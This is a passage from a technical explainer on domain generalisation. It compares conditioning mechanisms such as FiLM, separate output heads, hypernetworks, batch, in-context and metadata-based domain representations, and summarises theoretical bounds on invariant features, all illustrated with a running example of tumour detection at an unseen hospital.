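The means and variances carry a lot of information about the domain. *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation* (2016) reports that a linear classifier given only these statistics from one layer could tell almost perfectly which of two image collections a batch of 64 images came from. However, *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) points out that using separate statistics requires knowing each input's domain at test time. The table has no entry for a fourth hospital. *Normalization Techniques in Training DNNs* (2020) describes a variant for domain generalisation that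 blends batch statistics with statistics of the individual image.

**Separate output heads** give each hospital its own final classifier on top of shared features. A head can weight the features in any way, so it can express anything that FiLM can when FiLM is applied just before a linear classifier. It cannot change the features, which limits it if different stains distort the early layers. *Revisiting Batch Normalization* found effects of domain shift in both shallow and deep layers, and concluded that adapting the output layer alone is not enough.

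Giving each domain its own head adds few parameters when there are two classes, but many when there are thousands. *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* includes a species recognition task with 8,142 classes and 14 biomes. One linear classifier for this task has 16.7 million parameters, so 14 heads have 234 million. The FiLM version has 22 million, including a network that encodes location, and the concatenation version has 19 million. Separate heads also divide the training data, since each learns mainly from its own domain. For a new domain, the multi-head method in this comparison averages the heads' predictions, weighted by how closely the new domain is related to each training domain.

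A **hypernetwork** generates the weights of another network, so in principle each domain can have a completely different layer. Suppose a hospital's scanner lets some of the blue signal leak into the red channel. Correcting this means subtracting a fraction of the blue value from the red one. A generated weight matrix can do this, but a FiLM layer can't, because each of its outputs depends on only one input feature.

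The other mechanisms are restricted hypernetworks. *MetaSDF* (2020) shows that concatenation is equivalent to a hypernetwork that generates only biases, and *Generalizing to New Physical Systems via Context-Informed Dynamics Model* (2022) shows that FiLM with linear maps is equivalent to one that generates only a normalisation layer's scales and offsets. If a layer with weight matrix W follows FiLM, the scales multiply the columns of W, so z can change the matrix's 65,536 entries only through 256 scales.

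*Neural Conditional Transport Maps* (2025), a paper on learning maps between probability distributions, argues that feature modulation can only adjust existing computations and fails when conditions require different ones. *Feature-wise transformations* describes a similar limit for networks that redraw a picture in another style. If the training data contains no striped styles, such a network may be unable to produce a zebra pattern, whatever scales and offsets it receives.

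*On the Modularity of Hypernetworks* (Galanti and Wolf, 2020) gives a theoretical argument for generating weights. It compares a hypernetwork with a network that receives an embedding of the context as an extra input. Under the paper's assumptions, the network with generated weights needs to be only about as complex as a network for a single context, while the one that receives an embedding may have to be orders of magnitude larger. However, the result doesn't limit the size of the hypernetwork that generates the weights. It also concerns which functions a network can represent, and doesn't show which ones it will learn from a few training domains, such as three hospitals.

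### Does a more expressive mechanism work better?

If z depended only on the hospital, three training hospitals would provide three values of z. Even FiLM's linear maps could then fit each hospital separately and behave arbitrarily for a fourth. A hypernetwork would have over a hundred times as many parameters to do this with. Monteiro and colleagues compute z from each image, which gives more varied values, though these values may still cluster by hospital.

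*Latent Domain Modeling* offers a direct comparison, in which the same type of location encoder supplied z to several mechanisms. The setting was subpopulation shift, not domain generalisation. With the stronger of the two main encoders, a different mechanism had the best worst-domain score on each of three tasks:

- On land use in satellite images, separate heads reached 55.8% accuracy, against 52.0% for concatenation and 51.7% for FiLM.
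- On predicting wealth from satellite images, FiLM's predictions had a correlation of 0.57 with the true values, against 0.54 for concatenation and 0.46 for heads.
- On species recognition, concatenation reached 71.1%, against 55.1% for heads and 49.8% for FiLM. A model without any location information scored 53.1%.

The least expressive mechanism performs best on species classification, by a large margin. This is plausibly because biomes differ mainly in which species live there, which is close to label shift. Concatenating location features just before the final linear layer gives each species its own weights on location, and so its own location-dependent offset. With FiLM, location can affect a species' score only through the weights that the classifier also uses for image features.

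Generating more of the weights can also hurt. *HyDA* (Serebro and Riklin-Raviv, 2025) is a medical-imaging counterpart of Monteiro's design. A hypernetwork takes features from a domain classifier and generates part of the task network. Serebro and Riklin-Raviv predicted people's ages from brain scans and averaged the error over two held-out datasets. The mean error was 4.16 years with no generated layers. Generating any one of three candidate layers near the output reduced it to between 3.79 and 3.99 years, but generating all three brought it back to 4.17. The standard deviations were 0.11 to 0.35 years, so the smaller differences may be noise. Their explanation is that a network needs some weights shared across domains to retain what it has learned about the task.

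## Where does the representation of a new domain come from?

The most direct way to give a network domain information is a table with one learned vector z for each training hospital. Like the table in domain-specific normalisation, it has no entry for a fourth hospital. Monteiro and colleagues tried such a table in their pilot on handwritten digits. They used four distortions (flipping, swapped colours, blurring and rotation) as the training domains and undistorted digits as the test domain. The model scored 92.6% on new images with the training distortions, but they could not test it on undistorted digits because it had no z for that domain.

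One workaround is to add a row for "unknown". Volk, Ben-David and colleagues (2022) did this in *Example-based Hypernetworks for Multi-source Adaptation to Unseen Domains*, using a hypernetwork that generates a text classifier's weights from the name of the domain. They replaced the name with a placeholder in a fraction of the training examples, then used the placeholder for every new domain at test time. This lets the model run on new domains, but it treats a fourth and a fifth hospital identically.

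For z to differ between new hospitals, the model needs some information about each one. The table lists the options, starting with the least demanding.

| What the new hospital must supply | Where z comes from | Can identical patches from two hospitals get different predictions? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the patch to classify | A network computes it from that patch | No |
| A batch of unlabelled patches | An average over the batch | Yes |
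| Its earlier patches, unlabelled | A transformer reads them as context | Yes |
| Metadata, such as location | Similarity to the training hospitals | Yes |

### The input alone

Monteiro's main design needs only the patch as input, because the domain network computes z from it. The model does not have to assign the patch to one of the three known hospitals, so a stain halfway between two known ones can produce a z between theirs. In the digit pilot, this model reached 93.7% on the undistorted digits, compared with 92.5% for the unconditional model.

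The weakness is that z is a function of x, so the whole model is too. Identical patches from two hospitals produce the same z and the same diagnosis, so the model can't correct for label shift. Monteiro and colleagues argue that conditional models do not need to assume covariate shift, because changing z can change the prediction for a fixed input. That is true of the task network alone, but z can't change for a fixed image if it is computed from that image. Since the model has no extra information, any gain over ERM has to come from the architecture and the way it learns.

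Volk and colleagues built a version for text in which z is a short list of words:

1. For each training domain, they collect words strongly linked to it.
2. They train a language model to generate a "signature" of such words for any input.
3. A hypernetwork turns the signature into the weights of the task classifier.
4. In the full version, the signature also goes in front of the input text, so it affects how the network reads the text as well as how it classifies it.

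They train the signature generator separately because gradients can't pass through a list of discrete words. In one example, the input is a sentence pair about mail delivery on rural roads, from a collection of government texts that the model had not trained on. The generator produced the signature "travel: city, area, town, reports, modern", which mixes words from the travel and magazine domains.

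They tested the method on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of five text domains served once as the unseen one. The average macro-F1, which weights the three classes equally, was 65.6 for ordinary fine-tuning, 73.1 for DANN and 80.4 for the full version. The hypernetwork scored 77.4 with the "unknown" placeholder and 77.3 when only the hypernetwork received the signature. In this test, therefore, generating the weights from information about the new example helped only when the signature was also added to the text. The signature also has to use the vocabulary of the training domains, which may describe a very different domain badly.

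### A batch of unlabelled inputs

Several patches from one hospital can carry information that a single patch doesn't, such as the hospital's tumour rate. Suppose the pattern from the label-shift example appears in 90% of tumour patches and 10% of healthy ones. Then 50% of a hospital's patches show the pattern if half contain tumour, and 18% if a tenth do. In the second case, a network that averages this feature over a batch can estimate the tumour rate without any diagnoses, since (0.18 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.10. The estimate is noisy, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points for 50 patches and 21 for five. The network can learn to use it only if tumour rates vary among the training hospitals.

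Unlike domain adaptation, the methods below need the new hospital's patches only at test time, but they still have more information than ERM.

**Marginal transfer learning** is the oldest of these methods. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017) developed it in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* with blood tests in mind. A machine measures several properties of each cell in a patient's sample, and a pathologist separates one type of cell, such as lymphocytes, from the rest. The boundary between them shifts from patient to patient, so each patient is a domain. Pathologists find the boundary by looking at how all the patient's cells are distributed, which suggests that an algorithm could do the same.

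The method uses kernels, functions that measure how similar two things are:

1. For each patient, average the kernel functions centred on the n cells: Ψ = (1/n) Σ k′(xᵢ, ·). With a Gaussian kernel, this is a smoothed map of where the patient's cells lie.
2. Compute the similarity of two patients from the distance between their maps, for instance as k_P = exp(−‖Ψ₁ − Ψ₂‖² / 2σ²).
3. Multiply it by k_X, the similarity of two individual cells, to get k_P × k_X.
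4. Train a support vector machine with this product as its kernel. It scores a new cell by adding up the labels of training cells (+1 or −1), each multiplied by a learned weight and by its similarity to the new cell.

Suppose two training cells with equal weights both have a similarity of 0.8 to a new cell. One is a lymphocyte from a patient whose similarity to the new patient is 0.9, and the other is a different type of cell from a patient whose similarity is 0.3. The score is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.48, which favours lymphocyte. Without the patient term, the two cells would cancel out.

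If k_P is always 1, the method pools all the data, as ERM does. If k_P is 0 for any two different patients, it trains a separate classifier for each patient and has none for a new one. Blanchard and colleagues tried a constant value between 0 and 1, which always did worse on new domains than pooling. Similarity between domains has to reflect their data to be useful. They report that the full method did better than pooling on one synthetic and three real datasets. Training time for a standard nonlinear support vector machine grows at least with the square of the number of examples, so they use approximations for large datasets.

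**Adaptive risk minimisation** replaces the kernels with neural networks and rehearses the test situation during training. Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, propose several variants. The one closest to Blanchard's method works as follows:

1. Pick a training domain and draw a batch of K labelled examples from it.
2. Run a context network on each input to get a vector, and average the K vectors into z.
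3. Predict each label from its input and z.
4. Compute the loss from the true labels and update both networks.

At test time, steps 2 and 3 run on a batch of unlabelled inputs, with all weights fixed. The task loss trains the context network, so z encodes whatever information helps prediction, whether or not that information identifies the domain.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits in which each writer is a domain. The model misclassified a character that could be a "2" or an "a" when it had two unlabelled characters from the same writer, but classified it correctly when it had 50, which included both a "2" and an "a". Average accuracy over 35 unseen writers was 85.7%, compared with 80.1% for ERM and 82.3% for DANN. Accuracy fell to 81.5% when the training batches mixed writers, so most of the gain depended on grouping the training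 data by domain.

**Domain prototypes** separate the two jobs. Dubey, Ramanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Methods for Real-World Domain Generalization*, first train a network to embed domains, then freeze it and train the classifier. In each round of the first stage they sample a few domains, usually four, and draw two sets of images from each. The average embedding of the first set is the domain's prototype μ. Each image x in the second set, with embedding Φ(x), gets a probability of belonging to domain D that is proportional to

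exp(−‖μ_D − Φ(x)‖²),

and training raises this probability for the correct domain. Images from one domain end up close together and far from those of other domains. In the second stage, an ordinary classifier receives the image's features with the domain's prototype appended. A new domain needs only a prototype of its own, which is the average embedding of some unlabelled images.

Their largest test, Geo-YFCC, treats countries as domains and sorts photographs into 1,261 classes. On 15 unseen countries, accuracy was 23.4% with prototypes and 22.4% with ERM. It fell to 21.3% with the prototype of a randomly chosen wrong domain. This shows that the classifier uses the prototype, and that a wrong prototype gives lower accuracy than using none. The gain over ERM was larger, from 53.7% to 56.1%, on a dataset they built from ImageNet so that class frequencies differed between domains. This fits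 the tumour-rate example, since a batch average can carry information about how common each class is.

### When the batch is small, mixed or uninformative

Fifty images seem to be enough for a prototype. Dubey and colleagues found that performance on Geo-YFCC barely changed between 50 and 2,000 images and declined only below 50. Zhang and colleagues let inputs arrive one at a time and updated the average after each. Accuracy came close to its full-batch level within 10 images on rotated digits and 25 on corrupted photographs, although they had trained the model with batches of 50.

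Adaptive risk minimisation can fail badly without a batch. In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) measured its accuracy on FEMNIST at 49.5% with no other images from the writer and 83.9% with 25, while ERM scored 79.3% in both cases. A clinic that sends one patch at a time would be better off with ERM until it has accumulated a few patches.

A batch that mixes hospitals produces an average that may describe none of them, so the user has to know which patches come from the same hospital. Having too few training domains can also be a problem. Dubey and colleagues found that benchmarks with four to seven domains gave the embedding network too little variety, so they created extra domains by blending images from pairs of real domains.

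Even a large, clean batch is useless if the inputs carry no information about the labelling rule. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model gains nothing from P(X) if P(X) varies independently of P(Y | X). If the fourth hospital counts isolated tumour cells as "tumour" but its slides look like the other hospitals', a model cannot detect the difference from unlabelled slides, however many it has.

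Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, turned this into two checks that need only the training domains:

- Does a batch identify the domain better than a single image does? Train one domain classifier with the batch and one without it, and compare them.
- Does knowing the domain improve the prediction? Train one task classifier with the true domain label and one without it, and compare them.

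In principle, a batch can help only if it identifies the domain better than a single image does and if knowing the domain improves classification, although tests of these conditions can mislead when the classifiers are imperfectly trained. PACS met neither condition when art paintings were the unseen domain. One picture is enough to tell a sketch from a photo, and the domain label did not improve object recognition. As expected, a model with batches did no better than one without. On OfficeHome, a dataset of 65 kinds of everyday object, batches helped identify the domain, but the domain label again did not improve recognition.

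### Earlier inputs read in sequence

An average can also lose useful details. If only one of 50 earlier patches resembles the current one, it contributes a fiftieth of z. Gupta and colleagues avoid averaging with in-context risk minimisation (ICRM), which uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models:

1. Pick a training domain and draw a sequence of inputs x₁ to xₜ from it.
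2. Predict each label yⱼ from xⱼ and the earlier inputs x₁ to xⱼ₋₁. The earlier labels are not part of the context.
3. Add up the losses over the sequence and update the network.

At test time, the first patch from a new hospital has no context, so in theory the model should behave like ERM. Each later patch has a longer context, and the transformer's attention can give more weight to the most relevant earlier patches. The model needs no separate z. However, the same patch can get a different diagnosis depending on which patches came before it.

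On FEMNIST, ICRM scored 78.7% with no context, 87.2% with 25 context images and 87.8% with 100. Training on sequences that mixed writers reduced accuracy with 100 images to 80.9%. This is good evidence that the model learned to use information about the writer.

The gain on the lymph-node task from WILDS is larger but harder to interpret. ICRM scored 92.0% on the unseen hospital and ERM 68.6%, but ICRM reached 92.0% without context, so adaptation to the new hospital at test time was not responsible for the gain. Adding 100 context images lowered the score to 90.8%, and training on mixed hospitals made no difference. The transformer alone does not explain the gain, since the same architecture trained without context scored 50.1%, which is chance on this task. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training with context produced better image features. They also warn that a model may adapt to spurious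 correlations that are strong in a particular domain.

Recent work connects context with domains. Yan and Guo (2025), in *Context-Aware Self-Adaptation for Domain Generalization*, again use averages. They first train a model on the source domains, then train a module that adjusts it using the mean features of a small batch. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) treats in-context learning in transformers as domain generalisation, with a map from the distribution of the context to a prediction function, the same form as Blanchard's classifier.

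Other studies use contexts that contain the answers. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) tests on image domains left out of training, but every context image has a label. The fourth hospital could provide such labels only by diagnosing some of its own slides. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) studies a world model, a network that predicts what an agent will see after an action. Its context consists of earlier actions and their outcomes. The model was trained on individual mechanisms and tested on unseen pairs of them. With its weights frozen, accuracy rose from 31.6% without context to 69.3% with 256 context examples. Context was less reliable for an entirely new rule, a gate that sometimes blocks horizontal movement. Overall accuracy improved, but it fell when the gate should have stopped the movement, because the model often predicted motion straight through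 it.

### Metadata about the domain

A hospital that can't share patches in advance may still be able to describe itself, for example by its location or its scanner model. *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* computes z from location in this way. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Domain Generalization with Domain Relations*, instead use metadata to decide how much each training domain should count. Their method, D3G, has these steps:

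1. Train shared features with a separate output head for each training domain.
2. Compute the strength of the relation between each pair of domains. One part is fixed, such as geographical proximity, and a small network learns the other part from the metadata.
3. During training, also require the other domains' heads, weighted by these relations, to predict each example's label. This rehearses prediction for a domain without a head of its own.
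4. For a new domain, average the predictions of all heads, weighted by their relations to it.

Suppose the fourth hospital's relations to A, B and C are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their heads predict probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 that a patch contains tumour. The weighted prediction is 0.54 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.71, while a plain average would be about 0.53.

Yao and colleagues evaluated D3G on FMoW-WILDS, where the task is to recognise land use in satellite images from different regions and later years. In the worst region, D3G's accuracy was 39.5%, compared with 34.9% for ERM. ERM also received the metadata as extra input features, so the advantage came from how D3G used it.

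In a smaller version with 18 Asian countries, performance depended heavily on the quality of the relations. Worst-case accuracy was 26.9% with a plain average of the heads, 27.4% with fixed relations and 28.1% with fixed and learned relations together, but only 21.2% with learned relations alone. Fixed relations can also mislead. Turkey is geographically close to Syria and Saudi Arabia, but its residential buildings show more European influence, and the learned part weakened its links to those two countries.

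### A domain far from all the others

The weights in D3G's average always add up to one, so if the fourth hospital's relations were 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, ten times weaker than in the example, the prediction would still be 0.71. The user couldn't tell from the prediction that the hospital resembles none of the others. In a synthetic test with 15 domains, D3G worked for most unseen domains but failed for those without a training domain nearby.

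To detect unfamiliar domains, Müller and colleagues measure the distance from a new batch's representation to its nearest neighbours among the training batches, and treat a large distance as a warning. They tested this on predicting bicycle rentals from the weather, with winter as the unseen season. Predictions were still poor in winter, when mean squared error rose to 5.7 from 2.09 in familiar seasons, close to the 6.08 of a model without batches. But the distance separated winter from the familiar seasons perfectly, with an AUROC of 100%, where 50% is guessing. The same measure applied to single inputs reached 58.2%.

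The warning is useful if there is another model to fall back on. On a version of Colored MNIST, Müller and colleagues used an ordinary classifier for familiar batches and switched to one that ignores colour for unfamiliar ones. They assumed the second classifier was already available. The combination reached 84.1% accuracy in familiar domains and 73.1% in the reversed domain, where the ordinary classifier alone reached 10.2%. When they based the switch on single images, accuracy in the reversed domain fell to 14.0%.

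## When can each approach work in principle?

Whether a model should discard or use information about which hospital the data came from depends on what changes between hospitals. Theory gives fairly precise conditions under which each approach can work, although most results on invariance come from domain adaptation.

### The bound behind invariant features

The bound that motivated DANN comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers one labelled source domain S and one target domain T. For any two-class classifier h from a class H, such as all networks with a given architecture,

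ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ*.

Here ε_S and ε_T are the error rates in the source and target domains. The divergence d is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. The last term, λ*, is the joint error, which is the sum of the source and target error rates of h*, the classifier in H that minimises that sum. The full theorem adds a term for the error in estimating d from a finite sample.

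The proof has three steps:

1. In the target domain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree.
2. The rate at which h and h* disagree is at most ½ d higher in the target domain than in the source domain.
3. In the source domain, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Adding these up gives the bound. Suppose h has a 4% error rate at the source hospital, disagreement rates differ by at most 15 percentage points, and h* has error rates of 2% and 3%. The target error is then at most 4 + 15 + 2 + 3 = 24%.

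An algorithm can reduce the source error directly. It can't measure λ* without target labels, so Ben-David and colleagues treat a small λ* as a precondition for adaptation. The remaining term, the divergence, depends only on inputs. They show how to compute a closely related divergence from the errors of a domain classifier, as the proxy A-distance does. DANN tries to reduce this divergence by changing the features.

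In domain generalisation, nobody can measure during training how far the fourth hospital diverges from the three training hospitals. Making the three look alike reduces this divergence only if the fourth differs from them in much the same way as they differ from each other.

### How a smaller divergence can raise λ*

The joint error λ* depends on which classifiers are available. A label classifier that receives only features can't use information the feature extractor has discarded. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) prove in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that restricting the classifiers this way can lower the divergence but never raise it, and can raise λ* but never lower it. Shrinking the divergence, the second term of the bound, therefore doesn't guarantee a smaller total.

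Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example in which λ* goes from its best possible value to a useless one. The source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and labelled 1 above −0.5. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and labelled 1 below 1.5. The rule "1 between −0.5 and 1.5" is perfect in both domains, so λ* starts at 0.

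Now let the feature extractor add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no domain classifier can tell them apart. But a feature value of 0.7 has label 1 in the source domain and label 0 in the target domain, and every other value also has opposite labels in the two domains. Any classifier is therefore wrong about each value in exactly one domain, so its two error rates add up to 1, and λ* is 1. A classifier that makes no errors in the source domain misclassifies every target input.

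The inputs in this example satisfy covariate shift because a single rule labels all of them correctly, but the features do not. Johansson and colleagues point out that this can happen whenever a feature extractor merges different inputs. Suppose it gives the same features to two kinds of patch, one with a 90% chance of tumour and the other with a 10% chance. If the first kind makes up 80% of these patches at one hospital and 20% at another, patches with these features have a 74% chance of tumour at the first hospital and a 26% chance at the second.

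### Different label frequencies

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which applies to any method that makes features invariant. It uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, a measure of the difference between two distributions that runs from 0 to 1. Let d_Y be this distance between the label frequencies of the two domains, and d_F the distance between their feature distributions. If d_Y is at least as large as d_F, then

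ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_F)².

Suppose half the patches at hospital A and 90% of those at hospital B contain tumour. Then d_Y is about 0.38. If the two hospitals have identical feature distributions, their error rates must add up to at least 0.07.

That number is correct but much too low. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, show that the sum is at least the difference between the label frequencies, which is 0.4 here. Their paper is about fairness, so groups of people take the place of hospitals, but the argument is the same:

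1. If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, any classifier that uses them predicts tumour for the same fraction p of patches at both.
2. A hospital's error rate is at least the gap between the predicted and true fractions of tumour patches. The two error rates are therefore at least |p − 0.5| and |p − 0.9|.
3. These two gaps add up to at least 0.4 for any p.

With p = 0.5, the classifier could be perfect at A, but it would miss at least 44% of the tumour patches at B. With p = 0.7, it would be wrong about at least 20% of patches at each. Using a larger network or a separate feature extractor for each hospital would not lower these minimum error rates. Without the invariance requirement, the error rate could be zero at both hospitals if the image determines the diagnosis.

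The argument also extends to imperfect invariance. In the earlier example of two hospitals with tumour rates of 50% and 10%, if the best possible domain classifier is right a fraction a of the time on equal numbers of patches from both hospitals, the error rates add up to at least 0.4 − (2a − 1). This lower bound is 0.4 when the domain classifier is at chance, 0.3 when it is right 55% of the time, and 0 when it is right 70% of the time, which is the accuracy it could reach from the correct diagnosis alone.

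Zhao and colleagues looked for this effect by training DANN on pairs of digit datasets with different digit frequencies. In all four tests, target accuracy rose rapidly for fewer than 10 iterations and then gradually fell, while source training accuracy kept rising. The bound predicts such a decline, but overfitting to the source domain could produce a similar curve.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that combine invariant features with low source error "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. Matching features within each class, as C-DANN does, avoids the 0.4 bound. If features record only the correct diagnosis, they are identical within each class at every hospital, even when tumour rates differ.

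Requiring both kinds of invariance at once is much worse than requiring either alone. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), another paper on fairness, shows that if label frequencies differ, removing group information both overall and within each class removes all predictive signal. To see why, let g₁ and g₀ be the densities of the features for tumour and healthy patches, which are the same at both hospitals. If the overall densities must also match, then

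0.5 g₁ + 0.5 g₀ = 0.9 g₁ + 0.1 g₀,

which is true only if g₁ = g₀. Tumour and healthy patches then have the same distribution of features. C-DANN avoids this trap because its domain classifier for the combined data weights the classes as if they were equally common.

Invariance can also fail when both domains have the same label frequencies. In the example with shifted intervals, half the labels are 1 in both domains, so both lower bounds are zero, yet the error rates add up to 1. Zhao and Gordon show that if the best decision rules for two groups are close, invariant features lead to similar error rates for both, though both rates can be high.

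### Familiar features in unfamiliar combinations

Invariant features can also fail when the label frequencies are equal and a perfect invariant feature exists. Johansson and colleagues illustrate this with points in a square, and their example can be adapted to slides. Suppose tumour patches at the source hospital always have crowded nuclei and a pale background, while healthy patches have sparse nuclei and a dark background. At the target hospital, tumour patches still have crowded nuclei and healthy patches still have sparse nuclei, but the backgrounds are swapped.

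If half the patches at each hospital have crowded nuclei, half also have a pale background. Each feature on its own is therefore perfectly invariant and predicts every source label correctly. A classifier that uses nuclei makes no errors at the target hospital, while one that uses the background is always wrong, yet DANN's objective has the same value for both. No other method could choose between them from these data without a further assumption, because both rules fit the source labels and unlabelled target images equally well.

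The underlying problem is that the source's support, meaning the set of inputs that can occur there, does not include the target hospital's combinations. When the source covers every kind of target patch in sufficient numbers, and covariate shift holds, a model can learn the correct rule from source labels alone. The two hospitals may still have very different proportions of each kind of patch, and matching the feature distributions penalises that harmless difference. Johansson and colleagues show that MMD can even be larger when the source covers the target completely than when it covers only part of it.

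They propose measuring lack of coverage instead, by counting regions where the source density is below a small threshold and the target density is at least as high as the source density. This measure is 0 for the covered pair and 0.33 for the other. In domain generalisation, though, nobody can compute it for the fourth hospital before its slides arrive.

Other methods also risk discarding too much information. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) argues that both DANN and C-DANN can violate conditions necessary for generalisation. It also tested an information bottleneck, a penalty on how much information the features carry. On PACS, a stronger penalty could reduce accuracy substantially, especially when sketches were the unseen domain. Accuracy was relatively better on unseen photos and paintings, plausibly because the network had kept cues such as colour and texture, which are enough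 for the training images but missing from sketches.

### When the labelling rule reverses

Conditioning has a clear advantage when the same input needs different labels in different domains. For example, suppose x is 0 or 1 with equal probability in both domains, and the label is y = x in domain A and y = 1 − x in domain B.

| Prediction | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
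| Always 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| x | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 − x | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| x in A, 1 − x in B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first four rows cover every possible function of x, and none has an average accuracy above 50%. A model that also takes the domain as input can reach 100%. A FiLM layer could do this by leaving x unchanged in domain A and using a scale of −1 and an offset of 1 in domain B, which gives 1 − x.

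DANN can't detect the problem because the inputs already have the same distribution in both domains. The divergence is therefore zero, and the domain classifier is at chance before training starts. The label frequencies are also equal. The difficulty comes entirely from λ*, the lowest sum of errors on the two domains that a single classifier can achieve, which is 1 here.

Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) develop a general theory of such cases in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*. They compare the best classifier that uses only x with the best one that also uses metadata m about the domain. Using the metadata reduces the error rate by at most the fraction of cases in which the two classifiers disagree. The lower limit depends on the margin, which is the difference in probability between the two most likely labels given x and m. The reduction is at least the average margin over all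 cases, with the margin set to zero where the classifiers agree. In the example above, the classifiers disagree half the time and the margin is always 1, so both limits equal one half, and accuracy rises from 50% to 100%.

Domain information improves accuracy only if it changes which label is most likely. If a pattern indicates a 90% chance of tumour at one hospital and 60% at another, the best guess is tumour at both. Knowing the hospital gives a more accurate probability estimate, which may matter for treatment, but it doesn't prevent any classification errors.

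If a single classifier is optimal in every domain, metadata can't lower the best achievable error. It can still help a model too simple to represent that classifier, but Zhu and colleagues prove that this advantage disappears as models become more expressive.

Their experiments mostly fit the theory. In the first, each annotator was a domain, and annotators often disagreed about a sentence's sentiment. Adding a demographic profile of the annotator raised accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5%. Part of this surprisingly large gain may come from profiles detailed enough to single out individuals. The second experiment tested predictions of star ratings by unseen reviewers. Adding 20 unlabelled reviews by the same person raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.4%, a gain about the size of the baseline's margin of error.

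The third experiment used PACS, where a picture of a dog is labelled "dog" whatever its style. Adding a short description of the style raised accuracy from 91.7% to 93.3% with features from a small pretrained network, and from 95.4% to 96.2% with a larger one from the same family. With the largest CLIP model tested, accuracy was 98.6% with or without the description.

### Does conditioning escape covariate shift?

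Monteiro and colleagues argue that conditioning makes the covariate shift assumption unnecessary. But they compute z from the input alone, so their whole model is still a function of x. In the example with reversed labels, its average accuracy therefore stays at 50%, however large the two networks are.

When an image clearly shows which hospital it came from, the domain network is not needed in principle, because a single function of the image can be correct at every hospital. Suppose the stain s is +1 at one hospital and −1 at the other, and a second feature c is also +1 or −1. A patch contains tumour if c × s = 1, so the meaning of c reverses between hospitals. The image contains both c and s, and patches with the same values of both have the same label at either hospital. Covariate shift therefore holds, and predicting tumour when c × s = 1 is correct at both.

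Conditioning can still make that function easier to learn. A linear classifier that receives c and s can get at most three of the four combinations right. A FiLM layer that uses s as the scale for c computes c × s directly and gets all four right. An ordinary network with a hidden layer can also learn the rule, though it may need more data or find a different rule that happens to fit. The single-input design changes the model's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some functions rather than others.

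Müller and colleagues warn that this kind of benefit can be mistaken for new information. If the true relationship is non-linear, a linear model with context may beat a linear model without it, even though a perfect model would gain nothing from the context.

Even a batch from the new domain doesn't help in the reversed-label example, because the inputs have the same distribution in both domains. If x = 1 for 30% of inputs in A and 70% in B instead, the best function of x alone always predicts 0 and is right 70% of the time. A model given a batch of 25 inputs can guess B if most of them are 1 and A otherwise. This identifies the domain, and therefore the right rule, about 98% of the time.

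Müller and colleagues prove that a batch that identifies the domain with certainty provides information about Y whenever the true domain label would. Under covariate shift, the domain label adds no information about Y once x is known, so a batch can't improve on a perfect model of P(Y | X).

### A guarantee for marginal transfer learning

The results above show what a perfect classifier could achieve, but not whether an algorithm can learn it from a limited number of domains. Blanchard and colleagues answer this question for marginal transfer learning, which describes each domain by a kernel average of its inputs. They assume that the N training domains and the test domain are drawn independently from the same probability distribution over domains, and that each training domain supplies n labelled examples.

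With Gaussian kernels and a bounded loss that changes smoothly enough, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For every predictor up to a given complexity, the average training loss differs from the expected loss on a new domain by at most

C [ √((log N + log(1/δ)) / n) + 1/√N + √(log(1/δ) / N) ],

where C depends on the kernels, the loss and the permitted complexity. The expected loss here assumes enough unlabelled test inputs to know their distribution exactly.

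The first term comes from estimating each hospital's input distribution from n patches. The other two reflect the limited number of hospitals, and more patches from the same hospitals do not reduce them. With three hospitals, 1/√N is 0.58, and reducing it to 0.058 would take 300 hospitals. C can be large, so these values are not error rates, but they show why a huge dataset from three hospitals may still be of little use for predicting at a fourth.

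Blanchard and colleagues also prove that the method is consistent. As N and n grow at suitable rates and the regularisation weakens slowly enough, the expected loss approaches the lowest that any function of x and P(X) can achieve. ERM can at best approach the lowest loss of any function of x alone.

This optimum is as good as knowing each domain's true labelling rule if P(X) determines P(Y | X). Blanchard and colleagues note that they implicitly assume this in their blood-test application. The example with 30% and 70% meets the condition, but the original reversed-label example does not, because two domains with the same inputs have opposite rules. The guarantee still applies there, but the best achievable accuracy is 50%.

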